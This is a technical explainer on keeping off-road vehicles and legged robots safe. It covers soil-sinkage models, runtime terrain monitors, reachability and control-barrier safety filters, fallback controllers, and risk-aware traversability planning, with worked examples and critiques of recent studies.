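A wheel sinks until this pressure, multiplied by the contact area, equals the load W on the wheel. The area itself grows as the wheel sinks. Naik, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Terrain-Aware Path Planning*, approximate it as b√(2Rz) for a wheel of radius R, which gives:

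> z = [W / ((k_c/b + k_φ) b√(2R))]^(1/(n + ½))

Suppose the survey vehicle weighs 400 kg, so each wheel carries about 980 N. The wheels have a radius of 0.3 m and tyres 0.2 m wide. With the paper's soil values, they sink 2.3 cm into loam and 7.6 cm into loose dune sand.

These results depend heavily on the approximation. The group's later work uses a contact area about twice as large, which reduces the figures to 1.5 and 5.2 cm, a bigger change than making the soil 20% stiffer produces.

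Comparisons with real wheels show even larger errors. *RoverDevKit* (2026) tested a Bekker-type model against three sets of measurements on artificial lunar soil. The model underestimated sinkage by a median of 52% in one set, was off by 28% in another and overestimated it by 385% in a third, where the soil was so firm that the wheel sank only 1 to 14 mm.

Those were small rover wheels, for which the theory is known to be weak. Meirion-Griffith and Spenko (2011) report in *A modified pressure–sinkage model for small, rigid wheels on deformable terrains* that Bekker's sinkage equation is inaccurate for vehicles with wheels under about 50 cm in diameter and loads under about 45 N. Their later paper attributes the problem to treating the contact area as a flat plate. The survey vehicle's 60 cm wheels are just above that size, so the sinkage errors may be smaller, but engineers would have to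 measure them.

The soil values are uncertain too. Kruger, Els and Hamersma, in *Experimental investigation of factors affecting the characterisation of soil strength properties*, note that the field test has no standard procedure and that the test setup may affect the values. Alger and Alger have built an automated instrument for this test and are assembling a shared data set covering peat, silt, sand and gravel at various moisture contents. Such data would help a team choose a realistic range for wet loam, but the team would still need to test its own hillside.

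### A monitor for soft and steep ground

*Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs* (Naik, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses Bekker's relation to check a planner's route while the vehicle is driving. The monitor varies k_c, k_φ and n by 20% in either direction and uses the combination that gives the deepest sinkage.

For the survey vehicle in dune sand, this raises the predicted sinkage from about 5 to 8.5 cm. Most of the increase comes from the exponent. Raising n from 1.2 to 1.44 roughly halves the pressure the sand supports at a depth of 5 cm, whereas reducing both stiffness constants by 20% lowers it by only 20%. With a sinkage limit of 7 cm, the monitor would keep the vehicle off sand it could probably cross.

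The monitor compares this worst-case sinkage and the slope with their limits for every map cell within sensor range. When it finds a cell over either limit, it responds in steps:

1. The vehicle slows to 2 m/s, even if its route does not cross the cell.
2. The monitor enlarges the dangerous area by the vehicle's minimum turning radius, half its width and a small buffer. For a survey vehicle 1.4 m wide with a 3 m turning radius and a 0.1 m buffer, this adds 3.8 m.
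3. If the route crosses the enlarged area, the planner looks for another route while the vehicle continues at 2 m/s.
4. If the planner finds none in time, the vehicle stops in the last safe cell.

The vehicle returns to normal speed after ten consecutive updates without a dangerous cell. The time available for finding another route is:

> t = (d − (v − v_min)²/2a) / v_min − τ

Here d is the distance to the enlarged area, v the current speed, v_min the reduced speed, a the braking deceleration and τ the delay in computing and responding. At 5 m/s and 10 m from the boundary, with braking at 3 m/s² and a delay of 0.25 s, the planner has 4 seconds.

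This calculation uses a single braking limit and ignores slope and friction. On a 15-degree downhill slope with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the vehicle can slow at only 0.3 m/s². It would need about 35 m to slow from 5 to 2 m/s, and would enter the dangerous area long before reaching 2 m/s.

Naik and colleagues tested the monitor on ten simulated maps, each 100 m square, with a programmed planner. They varied the allowance for errors in the soil values:

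| Soil allowance | Distance | Time | Violations | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 125 m | 25.0 s | 12 | 0 |
| ±5% | 130 m | 27.6 s | 5 | 2 |
| ±10% | 135 m | 30.8 s | 3 | 4 |
| ±20% | 148 m | 39.5 s | 1 | 9 |
| ±25% | 156 m | 45.8 s | 0 | 12 |
| ±30% | 165 m | 52.3 s | 0 | 15 |

They recommend about 20% as the best balance. At that setting, a crossing takes 58% longer than without the monitor. None of the random trials led to a stop, so the team arranged a case to demonstrate one.

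A violation here means entering a high-cost cell on the map, not sinking to a measured depth. The simulated sensors also revealed the true terrain once it came into range. The results therefore show that the monitor steers a vehicle away from ground marked as soft, but they don't show that the map would match real soil.

The paper's abstract describes the soil model as "identified in field tests" and mentions a benchtop loading check, but all the reported results come from simulation. The soil values come from the 2025 planning paper, where Naik and colleagues describe them as engineering estimates and "not site-specific measurements". They ran that planner on a real vehicle over 50 to 80 m of compact dirt, gravel and grass, but this terrain hardly tested its predictions for soft soil.

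The soil table is also too coarse for a wet hillside. It has one row for loam and field dirt, so the 20% allowance must cover everything from dry to waterlogged soil. The table lists fine gravel as much less stiff than loam, so the monitor would favour loam over gravel, which could be the wrong choice after rain.

The rollover check uses only the slope. It does not account for the 17 degrees that the survey vehicle loses in a fast turn unless engineers have already subtracted them from the slope limit. It also does not account for the vehicle's heading, although driving straight up a slope and driving across it carry different risks of tipping.

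Measurements taken while driving could replace some of the assumed soil values. *Tracking the Ground* (2026) describes a farm vehicle that used lidar to estimate how far its left and right wheels had sunk, both on packed gravel and on a seedbed freshly watered with the equivalent of up to 20 mm of rain. Such estimates could show that the soil under the wheels is softening.

### Worst cases, probabilities and rules of thumb

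The 15-degree slope limit and the monitor's soil allowance are both worst-case margins. Engineers choose a range for each uncertain quantity and require the vehicle to be safe at the worst values in those ranges. They don't need to estimate how often those values occur, which helps when data are scarce. But the margins protect the vehicle only if the true values lie within the ranges. Adding worst cases together can also exclude a lot of passable ground, because the survey vehicle will rarely carry its highest load through its fastest turn while its slope measurement is 5 degrees too low.

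A probabilistic margin takes such coincidences into account. Suppose friction measurements on wet grass are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The chance that friction is too low to stop on a 15-degree slope is then about 0.4%. If the standard deviation is really 0.07, the chance is about 3%, seven times as high. It would be easy to make an error of that size in the standard deviation with only a few dozen measurements.

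The calculation is also of little use for estimating the risk of repeated stops on one day. If rain has made the whole slope slippery, every attempt to stop there is dangerous, so a hundred attempts can't be treated as independent trials. A planner adds further bias because, in searching for the best-scoring route, it tends to select places where the map underestimates the risk.

Collecting suitable data takes a lot of driving. *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025) reports 14.7 km of tests that measured slip and how unpredictably two robots, weighing 75 and 470 kg, responded to commands. The tests covered mud, grass, gravel, sand, ice and asphalt, but only the lighter robot drove on mud, so a team with a 400 kg vehicle would still have no directly comparable data for a muddy slope.

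Rules of thumb need the least data. For example, a team might permit slopes up to half the static tipping angle, or 20 degrees for the survey vehicle. But the loaded vehicle tips at 19.9 degrees in its fastest turn, so this limit would be unsafe even with a perfect slope measurement. A rule of thumb can still be a good starting point if engineers check it against the physics and have experience with similar vehicles on similar ground.

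Designers can sensibly use worst cases where a mistake could injure someone and probabilities where it would only cause delay. In the monitor's results, raising the soil allowance from 20% to 25% adds 6.3 seconds to each crossing. If freeing a stuck vehicle takes four hours, the larger allowance saves time as long as it prevents at least one such incident in about 2,300 crossings. This calculation would be a poor way to decide how close to tipping a vehicle may drive above a footpath, because a rollover there could injure someone.

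Engineers can often let a vehicle cross more terrain without accepting more risk by making a limit depend on what the vehicle is doing. If the survey vehicle takes the 3 m turn at 2 m/s instead of 3 m/s, the deduction for turning falls from 17 to about 8 degrees, and the permitted side slope rises from 15 to 24 degrees. A team could use the higher limit provided the vehicle reliably slows down before reaching the steeper slopes.

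### Margins for a learned controller

Some of these limits do not depend on who or what is driving, so retraining a policy leaves them unchanged as long as the vehicle and its load stay the same. They include the angle at which a parked vehicle tips, the slope above which friction is too low to stop the vehicle with any braking technique, and the pressure that soil supports under a stationary wheel.

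The deduction for turning is different because it assumes that the vehicle never turns more sharply than a 3 m radius at 3 m/s. If a learned policy commands a radius of 2.5 m at that speed, the deduction rises from 17 to 20 degrees. If the policy outputs a speed and a turning rate, a separate program can enforce the assumption by limiting their product, which is the sideways acceleration, to 3 m/s². Even then, rapid switching between left and right turns can rock the body even if every command stays within the limit. Engineers would need a dynamic model or tests with the actual policy to find a margin for this rocking.

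Stopping distances assume full braking as soon as the vehicle detects danger. A policy may brake late or release the brakes early, so the calculated distance holds only if a separate program can apply the brakes. Sinkage also depends partly on driving, because a spinning wheel digs itself in. In the comparison where *RoverDevKit* underestimated sinkage by 52%, wheel slip caused the sinkage it missed. A policy that responds to soft ground by applying more power can therefore sink deeper than the static calculation allows for.

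Naik and colleagues' monitor is meant to work with any planner that outputs a series of waypoints. It could check the programmed waypoints of the 2-ton vehicle that Wu and colleagues tested, but not the route the learned policy takes between them. A policy that outputs only speed and turning commands has no planned route to check. Engineers could predict one by simulating the policy a few seconds ahead, but they would have to guess the sensor readings the policy will react to.

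The energy-based constraint of Baxter and colleagues raises the same difficulty. Their planner can reject a steering sequence that leads to a rollover because it chooses the whole sequence itself. With a learned policy, a separate program would have to determine, as each command arrives, whether the vehicle could still recover after executing it. The next section covers invariance proofs, which address this question.

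## Safe sets and the filters that enforce them

A program that checks a learned controller's commands must determine whether the robot could still avoid failure after carrying out the next command, not just whether it has already failed.

### States that have not failed but cannot be saved

The *failure set* contains the states that engineers want to rule out. For the survey vehicle driving towards a rock, it contains every state in which the distance *d* to the rock is zero or less. The *safe set* contains the states from which some available control action can still keep the machine out of the failure set, now and later.

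Suppose the vehicle is descending a 15-degree slope with a friction coefficient of 0.5, so it can brake at 2.2 m/s². From 3 m/s it needs v²/(2a), or 2.05 m, to stop. If the rock is 1 m away, the vehicle will hit it at about 2.1 m/s even under full braking, although it has not yet failed and its tilt and speed may both be within their limits. At 1 m/s, it could stop within 0.23 m. Similarly, once a quadruped has jumped towards a gap too slowly, no command can prevent a failure, even though none has happened yet.

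A fixed distance limit would have to be at least 2.05 m to protect the vehicle at 3 m/s, but that would also prevent it from moving close to a rock at 0.5 m/s to inspect it. The safe set's boundary is at d = v²/(2a), so the required distance is shorter at lower speeds.

That boundary accounts only for braking. Steering might save the vehicle in some states beyond it, so the true safe set is larger. Underestimating the set makes a filter intervene too early and delays the vehicle, but overestimating it can cause a collision.

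### Working backwards from failure

For most machines, nobody can write the boundary of the safe set as a short formula. Reachability analysis calculates it by working backwards from failure. Lin and colleagues use a standard form, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, in their filter for quadrupeds.

It starts with a function l(x) of the machine's state x, which is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. For the vehicle and the rock, l is the distance *d*. The method then scores each possible future by its worst moment:

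> J = min l(x(τ)), for all times τ from t to T

Here t is the present and T is the end of the period considered. A vehicle that comes within 0.4 m of the rock and then backs away scores 0.4. The value function V is the best score that the controller can secure against the worst disturbances:

> V(x, t) = max over u(·) of min over w(·) of J

u(·) is a sequence of control actions and w(·) is a sequence of disturbances, such as gusts or wheel slip. The safe set consists of all states where V is positive, which means the controller can avoid failure under any disturbances within the assumed limits. If V is zero or negative, the disturbances can force a failure.

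To calculate V, a program divides the possible states into a grid. At the final time T it sets V equal to l, and then it moves backwards one time step at a time:

> V(x, t) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′, t + Δt) }

where x′ is the state that follows from x after a time step Δt. A cell gets a low value if it is a failure itself, or if even the best command leads to a cell with a low value. With each step the program therefore finds states that are further from the failure but still lead to it, until the values stop changing. As the time step shrinks to zero, the rule becomes this equation:

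> min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w), l(x) − V } = 0

The function f gives the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V describes how V changes with each part of the state.

For the braking vehicle, V can be computed without a grid. The best action is full braking, and the vehicle is closest to the rock when it comes to rest, so V = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the rock, v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. At 4 m from the rock and 3 m/s, V is 1.95 m, the distance that would remain if the vehicle braked fully from that point until it stopped.

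The grid becomes unmanageable for a walking robot. Lin and colleagues used 600,000 cells (100 × 100 × 60) for only two position coordinates and a heading. A quadruped with 12 joints has about 36 state variables, counting the position, orientation and speed of its body and joints. Even with ten values for each variable, the grid would have 10³⁶ cells. Researchers therefore simplify the model of the robot, train a network to approximate V, or do both.

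### Limiting how fast the reserve shrinks

A filter that acts only when V reaches zero would let the vehicle drive at full speed to the last possible point and then brake as hard as it can. A control barrier function spreads the intervention out. It is a function h(x) that is zero or positive in the safe set, and the filter limits how fast it may fall:

> ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive decay rate. If α is 1 per second, h may fall at up to 2 m/s with 2 m in reserve, but at only 0.5 m/s with 0.5 m in reserve. If the condition always holds, h(t) never drops below h(0)e^(−αt), so it cannot become negative. Engineers call such a set forward invariant, meaning that a machine that starts inside it stays inside.

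As Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, explain, h counts as a control barrier function only if a command that satisfies the condition exists in every state. The filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed:

> minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

For the survey vehicle, h can be the distance left after a full stop, d − v²/(2a). At 4 m and 3 m/s, h is 1.95 m. If the vehicle brakes at *u*, then d falls at a rate of v and v falls at a rate of u, so

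> ḣ = −v + vu/a = −3 + (3/2.2)u

With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes −3 + 1.36u ≥ −1.95, which gives u ≥ 0.77 m/s². If the policy brakes at 1 m/s², the filter changes nothing. If the policy commands a constant speed, the filter replaces the command with braking at 0.77 m/s², about a third of the brakes' maximum.

The decay rate α determines how early the filter starts to brake. At 3 m/s and α = 1, it starts 5 m from the rock. With α = 0.5, it would require 1.48 m/s² of braking at 4 m, while with α = 2 it would not intervene until 3.5 m. All three values keep this idealised vehicle safe, so engineers can choose α for comfort and speed.

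The choice of h matters much more. A developer might use the distance *d* as h, which gives the rule v ≤ αd. With α = 2, the vehicle may keep driving at 3 m/s until the rock is 1.5 m away, but it needs 2.05 m to stop. This rule would be correct only if the vehicle could change its velocity instantly.

Computers also issue commands in steps instead of continuously. For a simple model in which velocity matches the command immediately, Yang and colleagues prove that this loosens the guarantee by a small error, which approaches zero as the steps get shorter. They consider steps of up to about 0.01 s short enough for training in simulation.

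*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes two practical problems with barrier filters. First, small changes in the measured state near the boundary can switch the constraint on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. Second, the optimisation has no solution when several constraints conflict or the required command exceeds what the motors can deliver. According to Lin and colleagues, basing the filter on an exact reachability value V avoids the second problem because V already accounts for the motors' limits.

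### When the ground has less grip than assumed

The calculation for the rock assumes a friction coefficient of 0.5. The table shows what happens if the true coefficient is lower while the filter still uses a braking deceleration of 2.2 m/s² and the policy still commands 3 m/s. The table ignores brake delay.

| True friction | Braking available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 m/s² | Avoids the rock |
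| 0.4 | 1.25 m/s² | Avoids the rock with 9 cm in reserve |
| 0.39 | 1.16 m/s² | Hits the rock at about 0.5 m/s |
| 0.3 | 0.30 m/s² | Hits the rock at about 2.6 m/s |

In every row, h starts at 1.95 m and the algebra is correct. But the proof assumes the vehicle can brake at 2.2 m/s², which is true only in the first row.

At a friction coefficient of 0.39, the filter contributes to the collision. Full braking from 4 m would have stopped the vehicle 11 cm before the rock, but the filter brakes gently at first because it calculates that there is plenty of distance left. By the time it requires full braking, the vehicle can no longer stop before the rock.

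Engineers can restore the guarantee by calculating h with the lowest friction the vehicle might meet. If that is 0.3, the vehicle can travel at no more than about 1.6 m/s, roughly half its previous speed, when it is 4 m from the rock. On ground that usually has good grip, most of that slowdown would be unnecessary.

### Handing control to a fallback

The safety filters described so far adjust individual commands. The Simplex arrangement, which Sha and colleagues described in 2001, replaces the whole controller when necessary. The main controller normally runs the machine and may be an unverified neural network. The fallback controller is simpler, and engineers have calculated the states from which it can recover the machine. A monitor predicts the state that the main controller's next command would produce. If the fallback could recover from that state, the command goes through. Otherwise,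 the fallback takes over until the machine is well inside the recoverable region again.

For the survey vehicle, the fallback could be a short program that steers straight and brakes as hard as the grip allows. The safety argument would then depend on this program, the monitor and the estimate of grip, so developers could retrain the driving policy without redoing the argument. But the monitor protects the vehicle only in states from which this fallback can recover. A poor fallback can recover from few states, so the monitor interrupts the policy often.

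Jäger and colleagues designed a version that reduces such interruptions. Their wheeled delivery robot must stay within 1 m of its planned path. It has two programmed fallback controllers that use the same path-following method, one set for 1 m/s and the other for 1.5 m/s. The monitor lets a command through if either controller could recover the robot.

The team calculated the recoverable regions in advance. A program divided all combinations of sideways error and heading error into cells and computed bounds on every path the robot could take from each cell. It kept a cell only if all those paths stayed within the 1 m limit and settled into a small core region. Because some bends make recovery harder, the program repeated this for separate ranges of path curvature. The computation took about 100 minutes for each fallback on a laptop. On the robot, the monitor uses only the curvature of the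 path just ahead, so it permits more than it would if it used the worst bend everywhere. Each check took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst, with 50 ms between commands.

To test the monitor, the researchers sabotaged the main controller by reversing its steering. They first used a simulation with the same equations as the proof. Looking one command ahead, or 0.05 s, was enough there, and in 4,000 runs the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. They then repeated the test with the real robot on circular paths of three sizes. Added up over the circles and fallback settings, the results were:

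| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The proof assumed that the robot's wheels never slip and that it reaches each commanded speed instantly. A real robot keeps turning the wrong way for a moment after the fallback takes over. Predicting further ahead adds a margin by making the monitor switch earlier, but the team found the necessary time by trial rather than deriving it. In a more detailed simulation, 0.5 s had seemed to be enough, but it was not enough on the real robot. Even 70 interventions without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 4% at 95% confidence.

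Jäger and colleagues also used the monitor with a learned controller, a network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run. The monitor predicted 0.6 s ahead, which the circle tests had not covered. A wet hillside would add much more slip than a pavement, so the 0.75 s prediction time from the circle tests cannot simply be reused there.

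### Protecting a quadruped from collisions

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar arrangement to a quadruped, but both controllers are learned. A fast policy runs until a trained value network predicts a collision, and then a recovery policy takes over. Lin and colleagues criticise this design because the value network predicts outcomes under that particular fast policy. Developers have to retrain the safety part whenever they adjust the policy, and if the policy is poor at avoiding obstacles, the network predicts collisions in places where a better controller would be safe.

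Their own filter approximates the optimal value function, which depends on what the robot can do, not on which policy controls it. They model the quadruped as a point with a heading that moves forwards at up to 2 m/s and turns at up to 2 rad/s. Everything this model leaves out, such as slipping feet or a policy that follows commands badly, counts as a disturbance.

The value network was trained on 1,000 generated flat areas, each with one to ten round obstacles and an exact value function calculated on a grid. It learned to predict these values from a lidar scan, the robot's state and a limit on the size of the disturbances. On the robot, a program estimates that limit by comparing the robot's actual position with the position the simple model predicts over a two-second period. If the robot has drifted 0.4 m from the prediction, the disturbance is about 0.2 m/s. A slippery floor increases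 the estimate, so the filter intervenes earlier.

The researchers compared the two systems using the fast policy from *Agile But Safe*, first in simulation and then on a Unitree Go1, a small quadruped. For some hardware trials they put an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle.

| Protection | Success in simulation (100 runs) | Average speed in simulation | Success on a normal floor (10 runs) | Success on an oily floor (10 runs) |
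|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 2.10 m/s | 9 | 1 |
| *Agile But Safe* | 80% | 2.03 m/s | 9 | 2 |
| Filter of Lin and colleagues | 91% | 1.22 m/s | 10 | 8 |

The new filter slowed the robot considerably, but the simulations give some evidence that slowing down is not enough to match its results. When the team made *Agile But Safe* more cautious, its average speed fell to 1.47 m/s and its success rate also fell, to 67%. The new filter's estimate of disturbances appears to matter more than its lower speed. Without that estimate, the filter's success rate with this policy was only 40%.

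The strongest result is that the same filter protected five controllers on the real robot, some learned and some programmed, including two that ignored obstacles and headed straight for the goal. On the oily floor, they collided in 48 of 50 runs without the filter and in 9 of 50 with it. On the normal floor, the figures were 31 and 1.

Nine collisions in 50 runs are still far from a guarantee. The team showed the filter working on rough outdoor ground but gave no success rates for those trials. The filter also covers only collisions, because it models the robot as a point with a heading and so cannot represent a fall. On a hillside, it might steer a quadruped around a tree and onto a slope too steep to stand on, since its value function does not count a fall as a failure.

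### Rollover, immobility and misplaced feet

In *T-CBF*, Gupta and Xiao (2025) trained a barrier function for two hazards that matter more off-road, rolling over and getting stuck. They manually drove a one-tenth scale vehicle over rocks and collected just over 4,000 height maps of the ground around it. Half of the samples were unsafe, meaning the vehicle had pitched or rolled beyond a threshold or had hardly moved despite strong motor commands. A network learned to give safe samples a positive value and unsafe ones a negative one. It also received the command during training, since the same patch of rock may be safe at one speed and steering angle but not at another. A planner then searched for short manoeuvres that satisfied a condition on this value.

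With the new planner, the vehicle never rolled over or got stuck in 30 runs on a rock course at three levels of difficulty. With two earlier planners from the same research group, it avoided both problems in 26 and 23 of 30 runs. These runs counted as successes whether or not the vehicle reached its goal. In a simulator, the vehicle reached its goal in 60.7% of runs with the new planner and 58.2% with the better of the older ones. Gupta and Xiao attribute the small difference partly to slipping tyres and to simulated height maps that differed from the real ones used in training.

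The condition in their planner is weaker than a true barrier condition. As printed, it is

> h(next) + αh(now) ≥ 0

with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and the present value is 1, the next value may be as low as −0.5, which is in the unsafe region. A barrier condition for discrete steps requires h(next) ≥ ρh(now), with ρ between 0 and 1, so that a positive value can never become negative. The 30 successful runs are therefore evidence that the network recognises dangerous rocks, but the condition does not prove that the vehicle stays in the safe set.

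A quadruped in clutter needs to avoid collisions with its legs as well as its body. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shield-Loco* that barrier functions are exceptionally difficult to construct for feet that keep making and breaking contact, and that simplified models miss leg collisions. Their filter instead changes where the robot puts its feet. The walking policy turns target foot positions into joint movements. Before passing the targets to the policy, the filter simulates the whole robot over the next five footsteps. If the simulation predicts a collision, the filter tries 512 variations of the steps at a time, keeps those that avoid the obstacles and stay close to the original plan, and refines them over three rounds.

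In simulation, the robot still touched an obstacle for about 30 time steps per test, fewer than with barrier and reachability filters based on a simplified model. Most of these contacts happened while a leg was swinging between two safe footholds or when the policy took an extra step of its own.

For the optimiser that followed the original plan most closely, more computation made the result worse. Doubling the rounds from three to six reduced the number of unsafe plans from 9.1 to 6.5 but increased the number of time steps in contact from 28.6 to 45.8. The calculation took 0.64 s instead of 0.26 s, and the robot had moved by the time it finished. A filter for a moving robot therefore needs a time limit as well as an accurate prediction.

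Shirwatkar and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee. They tested it only on flat ground, and the program had to be given the shape and position of every obstacle beforehand. All trials with the real robot succeeded, but a cable connected the robot to an external computer, which a survey robot on a hillside could not rely on.

### Keeping the filter or training the policy to do without it

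Researchers disagree about whether a filter should stay on the robot. Lin and colleagues argue for keeping it because a training penalty guarantees nothing and a separate filter remains in place when developers change the policy.

Yang and colleagues want the policy to learn the constraint well enough that the robot no longer needs a filter. They object to run-time filters mainly because a filter needs computing power at every step and depends on accurate estimates of the robot's state, which a humanoid robot with noisy sensors may not have. A policy trained behind a filter may also never learn to be safe by itself, because the filter corrects every collision it proposes.

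Their method uses a barrier filter during training and also penalizes the policy for needing it:

> r = min(ḣ + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v_policy − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

v_policy is the velocity the policy proposes, v_safe is the filter's corrected version, and σ sets how quickly the penalty grows with the size of the correction. The ḣ in the first term is the rate at which h would change at the proposed velocity. Suppose a robot proposes to move at 1 m/s towards an obstacle 0.5 m away, with α = 1 per second and σ = 0.5 m/s. The barrier condition permits at most 0.5 m/s, so the first term is −0.5. The filter therefore reduces the speed by 0.5 m/s, which makes the rest of the formula about −0.63. The policy can avoid both penalties by proposing 0.5 m/s.

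To find out which part of the method matters, they trained four policies to steer a simulated disc past obstacles to a goal. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts, and tested some policies both with and without a filter.

| Training | Success with a filter in use | Success without a filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
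| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

Without the filter, the policy trained only behind it did worse than the policy trained with no protection. This confirms the worry that a policy can come to depend on its filter. A team that trains a policy behind a filter should not switch the filter off later to save computing power.

The results support the rest of the argument less well. Without a filter, the full method did only 0.8 percentage points better than the penalty alone, which could easily be chance. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers added random errors to the disc's motion (91.7% against 87.6%). But keeping the filter reduced the best policy's failures from 7.3% to 1.0%, which is a reason not to remove it.

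Yang and colleagues also ran policies trained with their method on a Unitree G1 humanoid without a run-time filter. The robot walked around obstacles that its operator had commanded it to walk into, and it climbed 0.3 m steps that made a policy trained without the method stumble. They give no success rates for these trials, so the comparison between 92.7% and 99.0% in a simple simulation remains the best measurement of the effect of removing the filter.

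Developers can train a policy with the penalty and also keep the filter. Such a policy seldom needs correction, so the filter would interfere little. A vehicle near a public path should keep its filter unless the filter's interventions cause more danger than they prevent, for instance by braking hard on a wet slope because of false readings. A small indoor humanoid with poor position estimates is a better candidate for running without a filter, since a bump would do little harm.

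### Which guarantees survive outside the proof

The theorem behind reachability filters guarantees that the machine never enters the failure set if V is exact, the disturbances stay within their assumed limits, the sensors measure the true state, and the machine starts inside the safe set. Real filters violate each of these conditions to some extent.

With a learned value function, safety can only be stated statistically, not with certainty. Lin and colleagues compared their network's predictions with exact values at ten million points in simulated areas it had not trained on. The network overestimated the value by more than 0.49 m at no more than 1% of such points. Their filter therefore intervenes when the predicted value drops to 0.49 m instead of zero. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require a margin of 0.99 m, which would keep the robot out of many gaps between trees.

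That 1% refers to individual states, not whole walks. A robot passes through many states on one walk, and the errors may cluster in places that the test points rarely represent. The researchers give the example of a spot completely surrounded by obstacles, which their training areas did not contain. In narrow corridors the filter hindered the robot too much, so they removed the 0.49 m margin and ignored all lidar readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. The statistical result no longer applied there. Before it could apply to a wooded hillside, someone would have to repeat the comparison with realistic trunks, banks and brambles.

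With a simplified model, the guarantee can still hold in full if the disturbance limit covers everything the model omits. Setting a very large limit shrinks the safe set until the robot hardly moves. Estimating the limit during operation avoids this but introduces a delay. The program compares predicted and actual motion over two seconds, in which the quadruped covers 4 m at 2 m/s, so the robot may reach an obstacle before the filter fully accounts for a slippery patch.

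Zhang, Shu and Mo (2026), in *SafeMind*, build uncertainty into the barrier condition itself:

> E[ḣ] + αh − κσ_h ≥ 0

E[ḣ] is the expected rate of change of h, σ_h is the standard deviation of that change, and κ sets how cautious the filter is. If the survey vehicle's rate is uncertain by 0.3 m/s and κ is 2, the required braking at 4 m from the rock rises from 0.77 to 1.21 m/s². This gives a probability of staying safe rather than a certainty, and it depends on a good estimate of σ_h. For quadrupeds, Zhang and colleagues further limit their claim to the periods between contact changes. A new period starts whenever a foot lands or lifts off, and they do not offer a proof across arbitrary sequences of impacts. A quadruped trotting at three strides a second changes contact at least six times a second.

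Engineers can allow for a sensor error whose size they know. If the lidar may overstate the distance to the rock by up to 0.3 m, they subtract 0.3 m from h, and the required braking rises from 0.77 to 0.99 m/s². They cannot correct h this way for an object the sensors miss. If grass hid a ditch, the filter would calculate h from the next visible obstacle, perhaps 20 m away, and let the policy drive into the ditch at full speed.

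## Estimating terrain risk and raising alarms while driving

A limit on slope or grip protects a vehicle only if the vehicle can estimate how close the ground ahead is to that limit. The braking filter in the previous section failed when friction was lower than assumed. Many off-road machines therefore carry a trained model that estimates traversability from camera and lidar data. A few research machines also have an alarm that warns when a drive is becoming dangerous.

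### Learning grip from the machine's own driving

A robot can produce its own training data by driving, so people don't have to label terrain images by hand. Hand labeling is slow and depends on guesses about how a particular machine copes with mud or bushes. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) uses *traction*, the ratio of the speed a robot achieves to the speed its controller commanded. If the survey vehicle's controller commands 2 m/s and the vehicle moves at 1.4 m/s, its traction is 0.7. Turning has a separate traction value.

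In one data set, a person drove a wheeled robot through a forest for ten minutes while a program recorded traction 20 times a second. The program also built a map of ground heights and terrain types, such as grass, bushes and mulch. For every map cell the robot crossed, the program stored a histogram of the measured traction. A neural network then learned to predict the histogram from the heights and terrain types, so that it could estimate traction on ground the robot had not yet driven on.

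Only this traction model is learned, and a programmed planner chooses the robot's commands.

### Variation in the ground and missing data

The histogram for bushes may have two peaks because some bushes bend under the robot and hardly slow it, while others that look the same have stiff stems and stop it. More driving would measure the peaks more precisely but would not merge them. Engineers call variation that remains because the sensors cannot distinguish the cases *aleatoric* uncertainty.

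*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing training data. A network trained on ten minutes of driving in a dry forest has little information about bogs, and an hour of driving in bogs would reduce its uncertainty. The distinction matters because a network can predict a narrow histogram for a bog even if it has never encountered one, which makes the prediction look reliable when it is close to a guess. A planner can allow for a wide histogram by preparing for its bad outcomes, but it needs a separate warning when the histogram itself is untrustworthy.

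### Planning for the bad tail of outcomes

Cai and colleagues handle variation in the ground by planning with the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). For traction, this is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 0.4 it is the average of the worst 40%, and with α = 1 it is the ordinary mean.

Suppose the survey vehicle can cross 12 m of long grass or 12 m of gravel at a commanded speed of 2 m/s. In the grass, traction is 0.9 with a probability of 70% and 0.2 with a probability of 30%. On the gravel it is always 0.65. The worst 40% of outcomes in the grass consist of the 30% at 0.2 and another 10% at 0.9, so

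> CVaR = (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.4 = 0.375

| | Long grass | Gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean traction | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Crossing time predicted from the mean | 8.7 s | 9.2 s |
| CVaR of traction, α = 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.65 |
| Crossing time predicted from the CVaR | 16 s | 9.2 s |

A planner that uses the mean picks the grass, while one that uses the CVaR picks the gravel, which is also faster on average. The vehicle needs 6.7 s in easy grass and 30 s in difficult grass, so its average time in grass is 13.7 s, not the 8.7 s calculated from mean traction.

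The planner simulates 1,024 candidate command sequences, using the CVaR of traction at each location, to look for the quickest route to the goal. Because turning has its own traction value, the simulation also shows when the robot would turn too wide.

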